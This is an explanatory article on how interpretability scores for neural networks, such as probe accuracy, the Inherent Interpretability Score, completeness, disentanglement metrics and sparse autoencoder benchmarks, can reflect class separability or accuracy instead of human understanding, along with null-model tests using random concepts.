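# When interpretability scores measure class separability or accuracy instead of human understanding

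## What interpretability scores are meant to measure

An interpretability score is a number that researchers offer as a measure of how well people can understand a neural network, part of one, or an explanation of what one does. Engineers choose how a network learns from examples, but nobody writes the rules it ends up using, and the people who trained it usually cannot tell how it reached a given answer. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or to present something "in understandable terms to a human". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network more practically, as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other goal, such as controlling it better.

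Both definitions are about people. Legibility here means how well people can understand the model from a representation or an explanation, as shown by what they can then do. But many published scores involve no people. A program computes them from the network's internal numbers and the labels of a test set, and some can rise simply because the network has become better at its task.

### Representations, units and probes

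*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gives the example of a network that sorts photographs of the savannah into "lion" and "no lion". Starting from the pixels, each layer computes a new list of numbers, which is that layer's representation of the photograph. The last layer is a classifier. For each class, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, and it then converts the sums into probabilities. Accuracy, the usual measure of performance, is the share of new photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

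A unit is one coordinate of a representation. Ideally, a unit's value is large when, for example, a mane is in view and near zero otherwise, but often the same unit also responds to other things, such as dry grass and car tyres. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call such units polysemantic and describe how the field has moved from single units to features. A feature is a direction in the representation (a particular mixture of units) that carries one meaning. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes what the model does. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

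To find out what information a layer holds, researchers often freeze the network, collect the layer's representations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed along the network. They put probes into ResNet-50, an image network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and trained each probe to predict the class. The probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, the probe after the first block 94%, and the probe after the last block 31%. The error rate fell at almost every step in between.

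The probe here measures whether a linear classifier can separate the classes. Even an untrained network can make them easier to separate. Alain and Bengio found that in a small network for handwritten digits, random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. As Barez and colleagues stress, a successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information, since later layers may ignore it.

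The probe also does not test whether a person could read the same information. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion next to a hexadecimal dump of the file. The dump holds more information, but only the photograph would help someone who had to escape the lion. They use this comparison to argue that a representation has to be convenient for whatever uses it next. In a network, that is a linear classifier, which can easily use two thousand unlabelled numbers that a person would struggle to interpret.

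### Class separability

Class separability is how far apart examples of different classes lie in a representation, relative to the spread within each class. Let μ₁ be the average representation of the lion photographs and σ₁² their variance, meaning their average squared distance from μ₁. Let μ₂ and σ₂² be the same for the photographs without lions. A simple measure is then

S = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / [(σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2]

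or the squared distance between the class means over the average variance within a class. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, use the same fraction upside down, so that small values mean well-separated classes. For more than two classes there is the Fisher ratio, which *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) computes as the scatter of the class means around the overall mean, divided by the scatter of the examples around their own class means.

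Separability and accuracy usually rise together, but they are different quantities. If the representation is a single number and both classes follow bell curves with variance 1 and means 4 apart, S is 16, and a cut-off halfway between the means classifies 97.7% of the photographs correctly. Halving the standard deviation raises S to 64 and accuracy to 99.997%. Halving it again raises S to 256 but leaves accuracy almost unchanged. S can also be low when accuracy is perfect. If the classes form two long parallel strips, one unit apart and with a variance of 100 along their length, S is only about 0.01, yet a straight line between the strips classifies every photograph correctly.

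Ordinary training raises S. As a classifier trains, its representations of each class cluster more tightly around the class mean, which is called neural collapse. Galanti and colleagues show that this also happens for new examples and even new classes. A score that follows S will therefore rise during training for this reason alone. Higher separability is also not better for every purpose. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares networks trained with different objectives and finds that greater class separation goes with higher accuracy on the original task but less useful features for other tasks.

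Two tight, distant clusters show that the network distinguishes the classes, but not how it does so. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. Such a model could separate fish from everything else very cleanly on its test photographs, and someone who looked only at the separation would not learn that the model relied on fingers.

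### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort interpretability evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation* illustrates the scheme with software that marks fractures in X-rays.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts real users on the real task. Radiologists work with the fracture software, and the researcher looks at whether the explanations help, for instance in catching errors. The baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend is how much explanations written by other people help.
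- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps the people and simplifies the task. Laypeople might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (a test of simulatability), or say what would have to change in the input for the model to answer differently.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. A formal quantity serves as a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, on the assumption that people follow shallow trees more easily.

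Testing people on the real task is the safest way to decide whether to install the software, but it is less good at isolating legibility. Radiologists who get a more accurate program may make fewer mistakes even if its explanations are useless to them, so the study has to vary the explanations while keeping the program the same. This is easier with simplified tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim want results on these tasks to depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether or not the model's prediction was right. For example, a participant who correctly predicts that the network will mistake a dog for a lion has understood something about the network.

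Proxies are attractive because studies with people take time and money. Barez and colleagues list human evaluation as a bottleneck in their proposed protocol, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives the need for scale as the reason to automate. But a high proxy score doesn't guarantee that people will find a model easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider proxies most appropriate after somebody has checked the class of models, or the quantity to be optimised, in experiments with people. Tree depth can pass such a check for decision trees, but it can't be used to assess other kinds of model. They also allow proxies when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical, which is reasonable as long as nobody reports the result as a finding about human understanding.

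It also matters how a score is checked against people. *Clarity* (2026) proposes a score for concept bottleneck models, which first score named concepts ("has a mane") and then predict the class from those scores alone. It also reports a study of 50 participants, whose judgements it places on a scale from −2 to 2 and averages into a measure of trust. Most proxies are tested less than this. But people can trust an explanation that they have misread or that misdescribes the model, so a trust rating is weaker evidence of legibility than success on a task they could fail.

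### How performance enters a score

Accuracy enters an interpretability score most directly when it is a term in the formula. For example, the Inherent Interpretability Score, introduced by Shen, Qi and colleagues in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* (2025), builds on the accuracy of predictions from concepts divided by the accuracy of predictions from the full representation. Other scores use predictive information in a similar way. The concept completeness score estimates how much of the information required for a task is present in a model's concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a case where this goes wrong. Five named concepts contain everything the task requires, but the model's last layer uses only an unlabelled vector derived from the same information.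 The completeness score is 1, although a person can no longer follow the decision.

Accuracy on the concepts themselves can also mislead. Researchers often report how many yes-or-no concept labels a model gets right as a sign of its interpretability, but *Clarity* finds models that score nearly the same on this measure and differ substantially in how precise their concepts are and how many they activate at once.

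An interpretability score can also reflect performance through class labels, even if its formula doesn't include accuracy. *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs, 2021) defines a score called introspectability. It averages the network's activations over all examples of each class, then takes the mean cosine distance (a measure of the angle between two vectors) over all pairs of classes. This is close to the numerator of S, with no term for the spread. The paper offers the score as a surrogate for interpretability, on the stated assumption that models with high values show trends a technically trained user can discern. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, an experiment with people would have to support that assumption.

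A score of this type does not necessarily rise with accuracy. Carmichael and colleagues ran an automated search over network designs for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When the search optimized for accuracy alone, median accuracy was 84.3% and median introspectability was 0.077. When it optimized for both, median accuracy was 74.6% and median introspectability was 0.196. The score depends on the task's classes, but that does not determine whether it rises or falls with accuracy.

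Class separability could also affect interpretability scores through the judge. To score an explanation automatically, researchers commonly give a language model the description of a feature, such as "manes", along with some samples that activate the feature and some that do not, and ask which ones match. *Circuit Insights* describes several such set-ups. One common summary is the AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a random activating sample above a random non-activating one. The judge is therefore classifying samples. If a network separates its classes sharply, some of its features may fire on lions and on nothing similar, and a judge could sort those samples even with a vague description such as "animals". A better classifier's explanations would then score higher without being better explanations. This effect is a possibility, and experiments are needed to measure its size.

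Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows that a good result on such a test may depend little on the explanation. Chen examined stored tests for features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. In these tests, a judge sees passages with certain words or word-pieces marked and says whether the marked pieces fit the explanation. Because of how the software built the tests, passages where the feature was inactive carried 3.6 marks on average and the others 1.9. A rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching passages) of 0.969, against 0.838 for language models that had read the explanations. Chen had given the rule the number of marks on the non-matching passages, but a version without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models.

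The giveaway in this case came from how the test was built, not from how well GPT-2 performs. Chen found no sign that the stored judges were following the count, and does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong. The narrower lesson is that the level of a classifier-style judge's score is evidence about an explanation only if it beats the scores of rules that don't use the explanation.

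### Confound or real correlation

Suppose a score and accuracy rise together across twenty networks. Accuracy may be a confound that raises the score in one of the ways described above without making the networks easier for people to understand. Or the more accurate networks may really be easier to understand. A network that relies on manes and paws could well be both more accurate and easier to explain than one that relies on patches of grass. Both can be true at once, in which case the score would exaggerate a real effect.

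*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) provides some evidence that how well a unit can be explained is related to model accuracy. The study matched units to combinations of labelled concepts, measured how closely each unit's activity overlapped with its combination, and checked the model's accuracy on inputs where the unit was active. For scene photographs, better-explained units went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.31. In a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, units that simple rules described well went with lower accuracy, apparently because those rules were shortcuts. The study concludes that the sign of the relation depends on the concepts one searches for.

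More correlations of this kind would not settle the matter if the score has accuracy or class labels built into it, because such a score could rise under either explanation. Settling it takes a test for which the two explanations predict different results, such as changing legibility while leaving performance alone. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) did roughly this by randomly rotating a representation, which mixes the units together but preserves every distance between examples, and therefore S. After the layers above were retrained, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, but the measured interpretability of the units dropped. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well on a task and differ on an interpretability measure. However, that measure was itself a match between units and labelled concepts, and rotation destroys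 the meaning of the units without removing the features, which now point in new directions.

Another option is to give the score something meaningless, such as a network with random weights. A valid measure of legibility should rate it low, and a high rating needs some other explanation. Comparing scores with one another can expose trouble as well. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applied two of them to an image model called DINO, one for how far a unit or feature sticks to a single meaning and one for how well a language model can explain and simulate it. On the first, the model's raw units beat the features of a sparse autoencoder at every layer. On the second, they lost. Whatever the two scores measure, it cannot be the same thing. Both also peaked before the final layer, whereas the probes in ResNet-50 did best at the end, so not every interpretability score simply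 follows linear separability. (The networks and data differ, which makes this a hint and no more.)

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from a study of six vision models of differing ability. Its 377 participants either clicked where a feature would fire on a new image or described the feature in their own words. Their success did not correlate with the models' performance on any benchmark examined. With only six models, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. A more robust result is that a model trained on class labels was easier for people to understand than all four newer general-purpose models of comparable size. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models are automatically easier to understand. The role of class separability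 remains unclear, because training on labels also increases the separation between classes.

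## Scores that contain classification accuracy

Researchers have often reported a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because image classifiers restricted to concepts that people can follow tend to make more mistakes. But Shen and colleagues found that among networks trained only to classify well, those with higher accuracy also had higher interpretability, and they argue that practitioners can improve the two together. They measure interpretability with their Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS), which is based on a ratio of two classification accuracies.

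### How the Inherent Interpretability Score works

The score is based on the idea that people can understand only the part of a representation that translates into familiar concepts. A classifier given only those concepts lacks the rest of the representation, so its accuracy drops. Shen and colleagues take a small drop to mean that most of the representation was interpretable. They compute the score in six steps.

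1. Collect a library of concepts. In the text version, the language model GPT-3 receives the name of each class and lists features that help to recognise it, things that often appear near it, and broader categories that contain it. Three other versions use patches of photographs instead of words: single patches, clusters of similar patches, or groups that a learning algorithm puts together so as to maximise classification accuracy.
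2. Find a vector for each concept. For patches, this is the average of the network's representations of them. For a phrase, CLIP (a model that rates how well a text matches an image) rates the phrase against the photographs. The concept's vector is the one whose inner product with the network's representations comes closest to those ratings.
3. Project each photograph onto the concepts. If the concept vectors are the columns of a matrix C, a photograph with representation x gets the concept scores Cᵀx, one number per concept.
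4. Choose a sparsity ratio s between 0 and 1 and set that share of the concept scores to zero, starting with the smallest in absolute value. With 370 concepts and s = 0.9, 37 remain.
5. Train a linear classifier on what remains, and divide its accuracy by that of a linear classifier on the full representation. The result is the accuracy retention rate, ARR(s).
6. Repeat the last two steps for several values of s, and take the area under the curve:

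IIS = ∫₀¹ ARR(s) ds

Suppose a network identifies 80% of birds correctly from its full representation and 60% from 37 concepts. Then ARR(0.9) is 0.75.

Shen and colleagues computed the score for 14 image networks from four families on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Within each family, larger and more accurate networks generally scored higher. The table gives their results for one family on CUB-200. The last column uses a variant of the score that removes the concepts most similar to the photograph first instead of last.

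| Network | Accuracy | IIS | IIS, most similar concepts removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.39% | 0.695 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-34 | 64.22% | 0.719 | 0.298 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.01% | 0.766 | 0.340 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.13% | 0.776 | 0.352 |
| ResNet-152 | 68.00% | 0.780 | 0.354 |

Accuracy and IIS are less closely related across network families. ViT-B reached 75.9% accuracy on the birds, well above ResNet-50, but its IIS was about the same, at 0.764. IIS is therefore not the same as accuracy, and Shen and colleagues point out that a network's architecture also affects it.

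### Does a higher score mean a more interpretable network?

IIS arguably measures more than a network's accuracy, because its formula divides by the accuracy of the full representation. A more accurate network therefore scores higher only if the accuracy of its concept-based classifiers grows by a larger proportion than that of the full representation. This happened in the ResNet family. The average accuracy of the concept-based classifiers over all sparsity ratios, obtained by multiplying IIS by the full representation's accuracy, rises from 44.1% for ResNet-18 to 53.0% for ResNet-152. That is a gain of about nine percentage points, compared with less than five for the full representation.

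Shen and colleagues also found the correlation with all four concept libraries, with a different method of fitting the concept vectors, and in networks that classify videos. They filter the text library to remove long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts that do not appear in the training images, and concepts too similar to the class names. Without that last filter, "a lion" could be the explanation for the answer "lion".

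However, the paper reports no study with people, and when Colin and colleagues ran one on other vision models, people's success did not correlate with capability. Inferring "more interpretable" from "little accuracy lost" assumes that only interpretable information passes through the concepts, and there is no algebraic reason to expect this. A linear classifier with weights W on the concept scores computes WᵀCᵀx, which equals (CW)ᵀx, an ordinary linear classifier on the representation whose weights must be combinations of the concept vectors. If the library has as many linearly independent vectors as the representation has dimensions, that restriction disappears and the projection loses no information, whatever the concepts are. The text library for ImageNet has 4,751 concepts, while ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 dimensions. Sparsification does discard information, but it also ignores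 the concepts' names. One could test how much the names contribute by replacing the concept vectors with random ones.

The agreement between libraries is also weaker support than it seems. All four versions are ratios of accuracies on the same class labels, and one uses concepts chosen to maximise that accuracy. GPT-3 proposes phrases because they help to recognise a class. If a representation makes it easy to see that a bird is in flight or that the sky is overcast, this does not raise its score unless it helps to identify the species.

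Another problem is that the area under the curve gives equal weight to every sparsity ratio. With the ImageNet text library, nine tenths of the range of s corresponds to explanations with more than 475 concepts per photograph, so most of the score describes explanations too long for people to take in. Shen and colleagues introduced sparsification because of this human limit, and they show that without it the classifier spreads its weight so evenly that no concept stands out. They also find that retention rises with accuracy at the individual sparsity ratios they tested, so the equal weighting does not create the correlation.

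The last column of the table gives the scores when only the concepts that fit the photograph worst are kept. Such an explanation would be of little use to a person, since it describes a bird mostly through features it does not have. The scores fall by more than half, so IIS does depend on which concepts are kept. But the scores still correlate with accuracy, and the relative rise from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 is larger (25%, against 12% for the original version). Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the correlation is an inherent property of the representations. It may well be, but a property that shows up equally well with badly fitting concepts is unlikely to be how easily people can understand the representation.

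The score is also high at the start of training. A network that guesses among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet is right 0.1% of the time, and a classifier on its concept scores is right about as often, so the ratio is close to 1. Shen and colleagues report this effect and say that it does not affect the use of the score on fully trained networks. This is a fair defence of how they use it, because nobody needs to rank networks that have barely started training. But a high score can't be interpreted without also knowing the network's accuracy.

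The trend may have other explanations. In the table, the score rises most between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, from 0.719 to 0.766. Accuracy also rises most there, but the representation grows from 512 to 2,048 numbers, which gives more freedom to fit the concept vectors to CLIP's ratings. The table doesn't show whether the higher score comes from accuracy, the larger representation, or both. In another comparison on the birds, CLIP's own image network scored 0.808 and ViT-B scored 0.764. CLIP's network was also more accurate (80.6% against 75.9%), but CLIP supplied the ratings that define the concepts, so its representations may fit those ratings better.

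Shen and colleagues then fine-tune networks to increase the score. Computing IIS at every training step would take too long, so they use a simplified version that replaces the named concepts with a matrix of 200 freely learned vectors and fixes s at 0.1. The training objective combines the usual classification loss with the same loss for a second classifier that works from the learned vectors. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.66% to 77.36%, and three other networks gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points. ResNet-50's IIS computed the original way, with real concepts, rose slightly from 0.953 to 0.958.

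This training uses no human concepts. The second classifier uses 180 unlabelled numbers per photograph and is trained to classify well. In a shorter run without sparsification, accuracy reached 76.62%, against 77.07% with s at 0.1, so most of the improvement did not need sparse explanations. The baseline is the original published weights, and the new training also used techniques, such as mixing patches of different photographs, that can raise accuracy without the second term. The result shows that an additional classifier can be a useful training aid, but not that making a network easier to understand makes it more accurate.

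*Measuring Self-Supervised Representation Quality for Downstream Classification Using Discriminative Features* measures classification performance and interpretability separately. It fine-tunes networks with a score that predicts which examples a classifier will get wrong, and this raises probe accuracy by up to 5.8% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. To measure interpretability, it compares heatmaps of the network's features with masks of the relevant parts of each image.

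IIS measures something useful to anyone building a concept bottleneck model on top of an existing network. The best such model in the paper classifies ImageNet photographs from text concepts with 86.85% accuracy, only slightly below the 87.99% for the full representation, and users can inspect and correct its concepts. In one example, the network misclassifies a washing machine as a dishwasher, and setting the score of a wrong concept (an oven) to zero fixes the answer. In another, the most important concept for a photograph of a dowitcher is "a sandpiper". Dowitchers belong to the sandpiper family, so the explanation is correct, but it barely explains what the network responded to in the photograph.

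### A toy example

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how retention can change while the concepts stay the same. Suppose the representation of a photograph is a single number that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The mean is m for photographs with a lion and −m for photographs without one. The score for the concept "has a mane" is the same number plus independent noise, also with standard deviation 1. The noise represents the information lost in translating the representation into concepts, and the amount of noise is the same in every row below.

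A classifier with a cut-off at zero is right with probability Φ(m), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below m. The concept score has a larger standard deviation, √2, so the classifier is right with probability Φ(m/√2) when it uses the concept. Retention is Φ(m/√2) divided by Φ(m).

| m | Accuracy from the representation | Accuracy from the concept | Retention | Retention after subtracting chance from both accuracies |
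|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.528 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

At m = 0.1, retention is high because both classifiers are close to guessing. It is lowest near m = 1 and rises again as m increases and the classes move apart. The separability measure S grows from 4 at m = 1 to 36 at m = 3, and this alone raises retention from 0.90 to 0.98. Shen and colleagues describe a similar pattern as real networks train. The score is high in the first phase and rises gradually later.

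The concept explains more at m = 3 in the sense that it is then sufficient to predict the class almost every time. It is no easier to understand, because a person who learns what "has a mane" measures learns the same thing in every row, and the concept score tracks the underlying number with the same amount of noise. The example has one concept and no sparsification, so it can't show how much of the trend in real networks comes from separability. It does show that retention can rise with accuracy while legibility stays constant, so a rise in retention alone is not evidence that legibility improved.

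### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use a similar ratio to measure whether a set of concepts is sufficient. They define the completeness score as

η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

To measure accuracy from the concepts, the test computes how strongly each part of an input matches each concept vector and sets weak matches to zero. A small network with 500 hidden units then turns these concept scores back into a representation, which the remaining layers of the original model classify. The test therefore reuses part of the original model, whereas IIS trains a new classifier.

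Subtracting chance solves the problem with barely trained networks, since a concept that supports predictions no better than guessing gets a completeness of zero. But class separation still affects the score. In the last column of the toy table, which uses this formula, the value rises at every step, from 0.71 to 0.97.

Completeness can also be 1 when a person cannot follow the decision, as in the model that decides from an unlabelled vector. The same could happen with an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model whose output depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. Completeness is 1 when all the features are used as concepts and 0 when one is missing, because the remaining features predict the output no better than guessing. These scores correctly reflect whether the concepts are sufficient to predict the output, but a person would find it very hard to apply a parity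 rule to thirty features at a glance, even with a complete list of them.

Neither ratio checks whether the concepts reproduce the model's individual decisions, since both formulas count correct labels. Suppose a model and a version of it that uses only the concepts each label 90% of photographs correctly. Completeness is then 1, but if the two never mislabel the same photograph, they disagree on 20% of all photographs.

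Yeh and colleagues distinguish completeness from intelligibility. They write that if completeness is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the model may rely on something that is hard to explain. They therefore add a term to their concept search that rewards concepts whose closest examples resemble each other. A concept's meaning can still be vague. For a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, they found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. The most frequent words for one of them include "movies", "like" and "see", and they can say only that it seems to be about the plot.

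Yeh and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people, using artificial images with up to 15 shapes, five of which determined the labels. Participants saw ten image patches close to a concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. With the concepts from Yeh and colleagues' method, they named all five relevant shapes. With the concepts from ACE, an earlier method that clusters pieces of images, they named 2.75 or 3 on average, depending on the version. However, participants agreed with each other almost as often about ACE's concepts (on about 4.7 out of five) as about the others, so people could apparently tell what a concept showed even when it had nothing to do with the labels. Only eight people tested each method, so small differences mean little, but the study measures understanding separately from sufficiency, which the ratio cannot do.

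### Disentanglement scores

Accuracy has a different role in scores for disentanglement, the property that each unit of a representation tracks one underlying factor. The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores are named after two generative models that learn to compress and reconstruct images. Researchers compute both scores on simulated images, so they know the factors behind each image, such as an object's position, size and rotation.

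The beta-VAE score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts which factor pairs of generated images share. The images in each pair have the same value for that factor but vary in the others. The classifier's input is the absolute difference between the two representations in each pair, taken unit by unit and averaged over many pairs. A unit that tracks only the shared factor has a difference near zero. A representation that ignores one of the factors can still get a perfect score, because the classifier can learn to predict the missing factor when every unit differs.

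The FactorVAE score fixes this problem with a simpler classifier. Researchers generate a batch of images that share one factor, find the unit that varies least relative to its usual spread, and predict the factor from that unit alone by majority vote. The score is again the classifier's accuracy.

These accuracies measure how well factors are recognised, not how well a network classifies lions or birds, so better task performance does not automatically raise them. They share a different weakness with IIS, because both rely on a classifier to interpret the representation. For example, a unit could encode rotation in scrambled order, so that 10° and 200° have neighbouring values and 10° and 11° are far apart. Both scores would rate it as perfectly disentangled because it still stays constant whenever rotation does. A person who slowly increased the unit's value and watched the object jump between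 angles would find it much harder to say what the unit meant.

### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Many of the scores for sparse autoencoders rely on probes. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures into a test suite and applies it to more than 200 autoencoders. One measure, k-sparse probing, takes a labelled concept such as positive sentiment and selects the k features whose average activation differs most between examples with and without it. It then trains a linear probe on those features alone. If a single feature gives high accuracy, the autoencoder has probably isolated the concept.

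Two further measures are based on how a probe's accuracy changes when researchers switch features off. Spurious correlation removal takes a probe that has learned to confuse profession with gender and measures how much setting the gender features to zero improves its accuracy on professions. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features for one class and tests whether the probe for that class becomes less accurate while the probes for other classes do not.

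Karvonen and colleagues classify these measures as concept detection and disentanglement, and reserve "interpretability" for a test in which a language model judges explanations of the features. Their results support the distinction. As the autoencoders grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, interpretability scores generally improved, but concept detection and disentanglement scores got worse for most designs. The best results on single-feature probing came from autoencoders with more than 200 features active at once, whereas earlier work had found the most interpretable features in those with between 20 and 200 active.

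The performance of the underlying language model also affects the probe-based measures. In Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, autoencoders that learn features at several levels of detail did clearly better at removing spurious correlations. This advantage disappeared in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model does not represent professions or demographics clearly enough for the tests to work, so they base their main comparisons on Gemma. Comparing autoencoders on one model is sensible because it holds the model's ability constant, whereas scores from different models would also reflect differences in the models' ability.

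Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested several of these measures on 35 autoencoders, using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Because the true features were known, the study could measure each autoencoder's recovery, which is the average match between learned and true directions, where 1 is perfect. Sparse probing tracked recovery fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 for most tasks with features that the autoencoders could be expected to learn. But with 16 features per probe, accuracy on single-feature tasks was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, although recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

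The other two measures did worse. At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation had essentially no correlation with recovery. Spurious correlation removal ranked 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders above a perfect one that Chanin built from the true features. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time on Gemma, both measures fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. Chanin recommends against using either. The good result for sparse probing concerns only recovery. The true features in this test are random directions with no meaning to anyone, so a high correlation with their recovery cannot show that people understand what an autoencoder has found.

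Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, use decision trees instead of linear probes. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) is meant to show whether one feature of an autoencoder corresponds cleanly to one concept. Let a₀ be the accuracy with which the best single feature predicts the concept, a₁ the accuracy of the best remaining feature after its removal, and G the average gain in accuracy from letting the tree use more features. For each concept, the score is

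FMS = a₀ × [2(a₀ − a₁) + (1 − G)] / 2

and the overall result is the average over concepts. If one feature predicts the concept perfectly, and without it the tree can only guess between two equally common answers, then a₀ = 1, a₁ = 0.5 and G = 0, which gives a score of 1.

Other values are harder to interpret. If two features each predict the concept perfectly, a₁ is also 1 and the score drops to 0.5, although a person could easily understand either feature. If no feature carries any information about the concept, all accuracies are 0.5, adding features doesn't improve them, and the score is 0.25. The ordinary autoencoders that Härle and colleagues tested averaged 0.27. That score alone doesn't show whether they had learned anything about the concepts, because a moderately accurate feature with good substitutes can end up at a similar value.

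The same paper introduces an autoencoder that reserves certain features for labelled concepts and trains them to be active exactly when the concept is present. It averages 0.52 on FMS, with the smallest improvement for toxic language (0.26 to 0.37) and the largest for private information (0.28 to 0.62). Higher scores are expected because the training optimises almost the same thing that a₀ measures. Härle and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on the FMS formula. Steering a language model's output with the reserved features raised the success rate from 0.64 to 0.72 for Shakespearean style and from 0.95 to 0.98 for toxicity, so the features affect the model somewhat more reliably. Neither the steering success rate nor FMS measures whether people find the features easier to understand.

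Some scores use no classifier but, like introspectability, still depend on separability. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compare the units of language models with the features of sparse autoencoders using what they call a concept separability score, which measures how much the distribution of a unit's activations differs between concepts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores features without concept labels. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on images that activate the feature strongly. A feature that responds to one kind of thing scores high even if it doesn't help any classifier. The score will still favor features specific to one class if the image model used to compare the pictures groups them by class. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*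 (2026) avoids this problem with a score that needs neither concept labels nor a separate model to compare the examples.

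## Testing scores on meaningless concepts and untrained networks

A null model is a deliberately meaningless version of whatever a score is supposed to assess. Researchers remove the property they care about, leave as much else as they can unchanged, and compute the score again. If the score stays high, a high score is not evidence of that property, though the original may still have it.

Earlier work on probes used this kind of test. Suppose a probe reads a language model's representation of a word and predicts whether the word is a noun or a verb. It may succeed because the representation contains this information, or because the probe has memorised which words are nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for memorisation by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, keeping that label wherever the word appears, and training a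 probe to predict it. The language model could not have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. Some larger probes did almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, so their high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence about what the representation contained.

### Random concepts

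Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply a similar test to concept bottleneck models built on top of an existing network. Developers leave the network unchanged and add a concept layer and a new final classifier. The concept layer usually computes each concept score as a weighted sum of activations. Developers mostly judge such a model by its task accuracy.

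For the null model, Schmalwasser and colleagues drew the weights of each concept's sum at random from a bell curve and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, bird photographs and a set of artificial images, accuracy approached that of the original network without a bottleneck as they added more random concepts. Models with named concepts, built with established methods, were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts.

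People can't learn anything about a photograph from its score on a random mixture of activations. The accuracy of a concept bottleneck model is therefore not evidence that people can understand its concepts. The Inherent Interpretability Score is built on such accuracies, so it also needs to be tested on random mixtures.

### Why random concepts carry so much information

With enough dimensions, a random projection roughly preserves the distances between points. For a finite set of points, this is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a later version for smooth surfaces, because there is evidence that a network's representations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the representation itself. If the representation has d dimensions and the surface has m, the number of random concepts that suffices is

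K = O(m · log(dVR / (τε)) · log(1/p) / ε²)

Here ε is the largest relative error in any distance, p is the probability that the projection exceeds this error, and V, R and 1/τ describe the surface's volume, regularity and curvature. K grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d, so it can be much smaller than d.

The separability measure S from the first section also depends only on distances. If two classes are far apart relative to their spread in the representation, they will be about as far apart in the space of random concepts. A score based on separability would be about as high for these concepts as for the original units.

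If the surface is flat, one can write down the classifier directly. Suppose every representation a equals Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and the columns of U are m perpendicular directions of length 1. If P is the matrix of random weights, the concept scores are c = Pa = PUz. As long as there are at least m random concepts, it is practically certain that one can solve this for z and recover the whole representation:

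a = U(PU)⁺c

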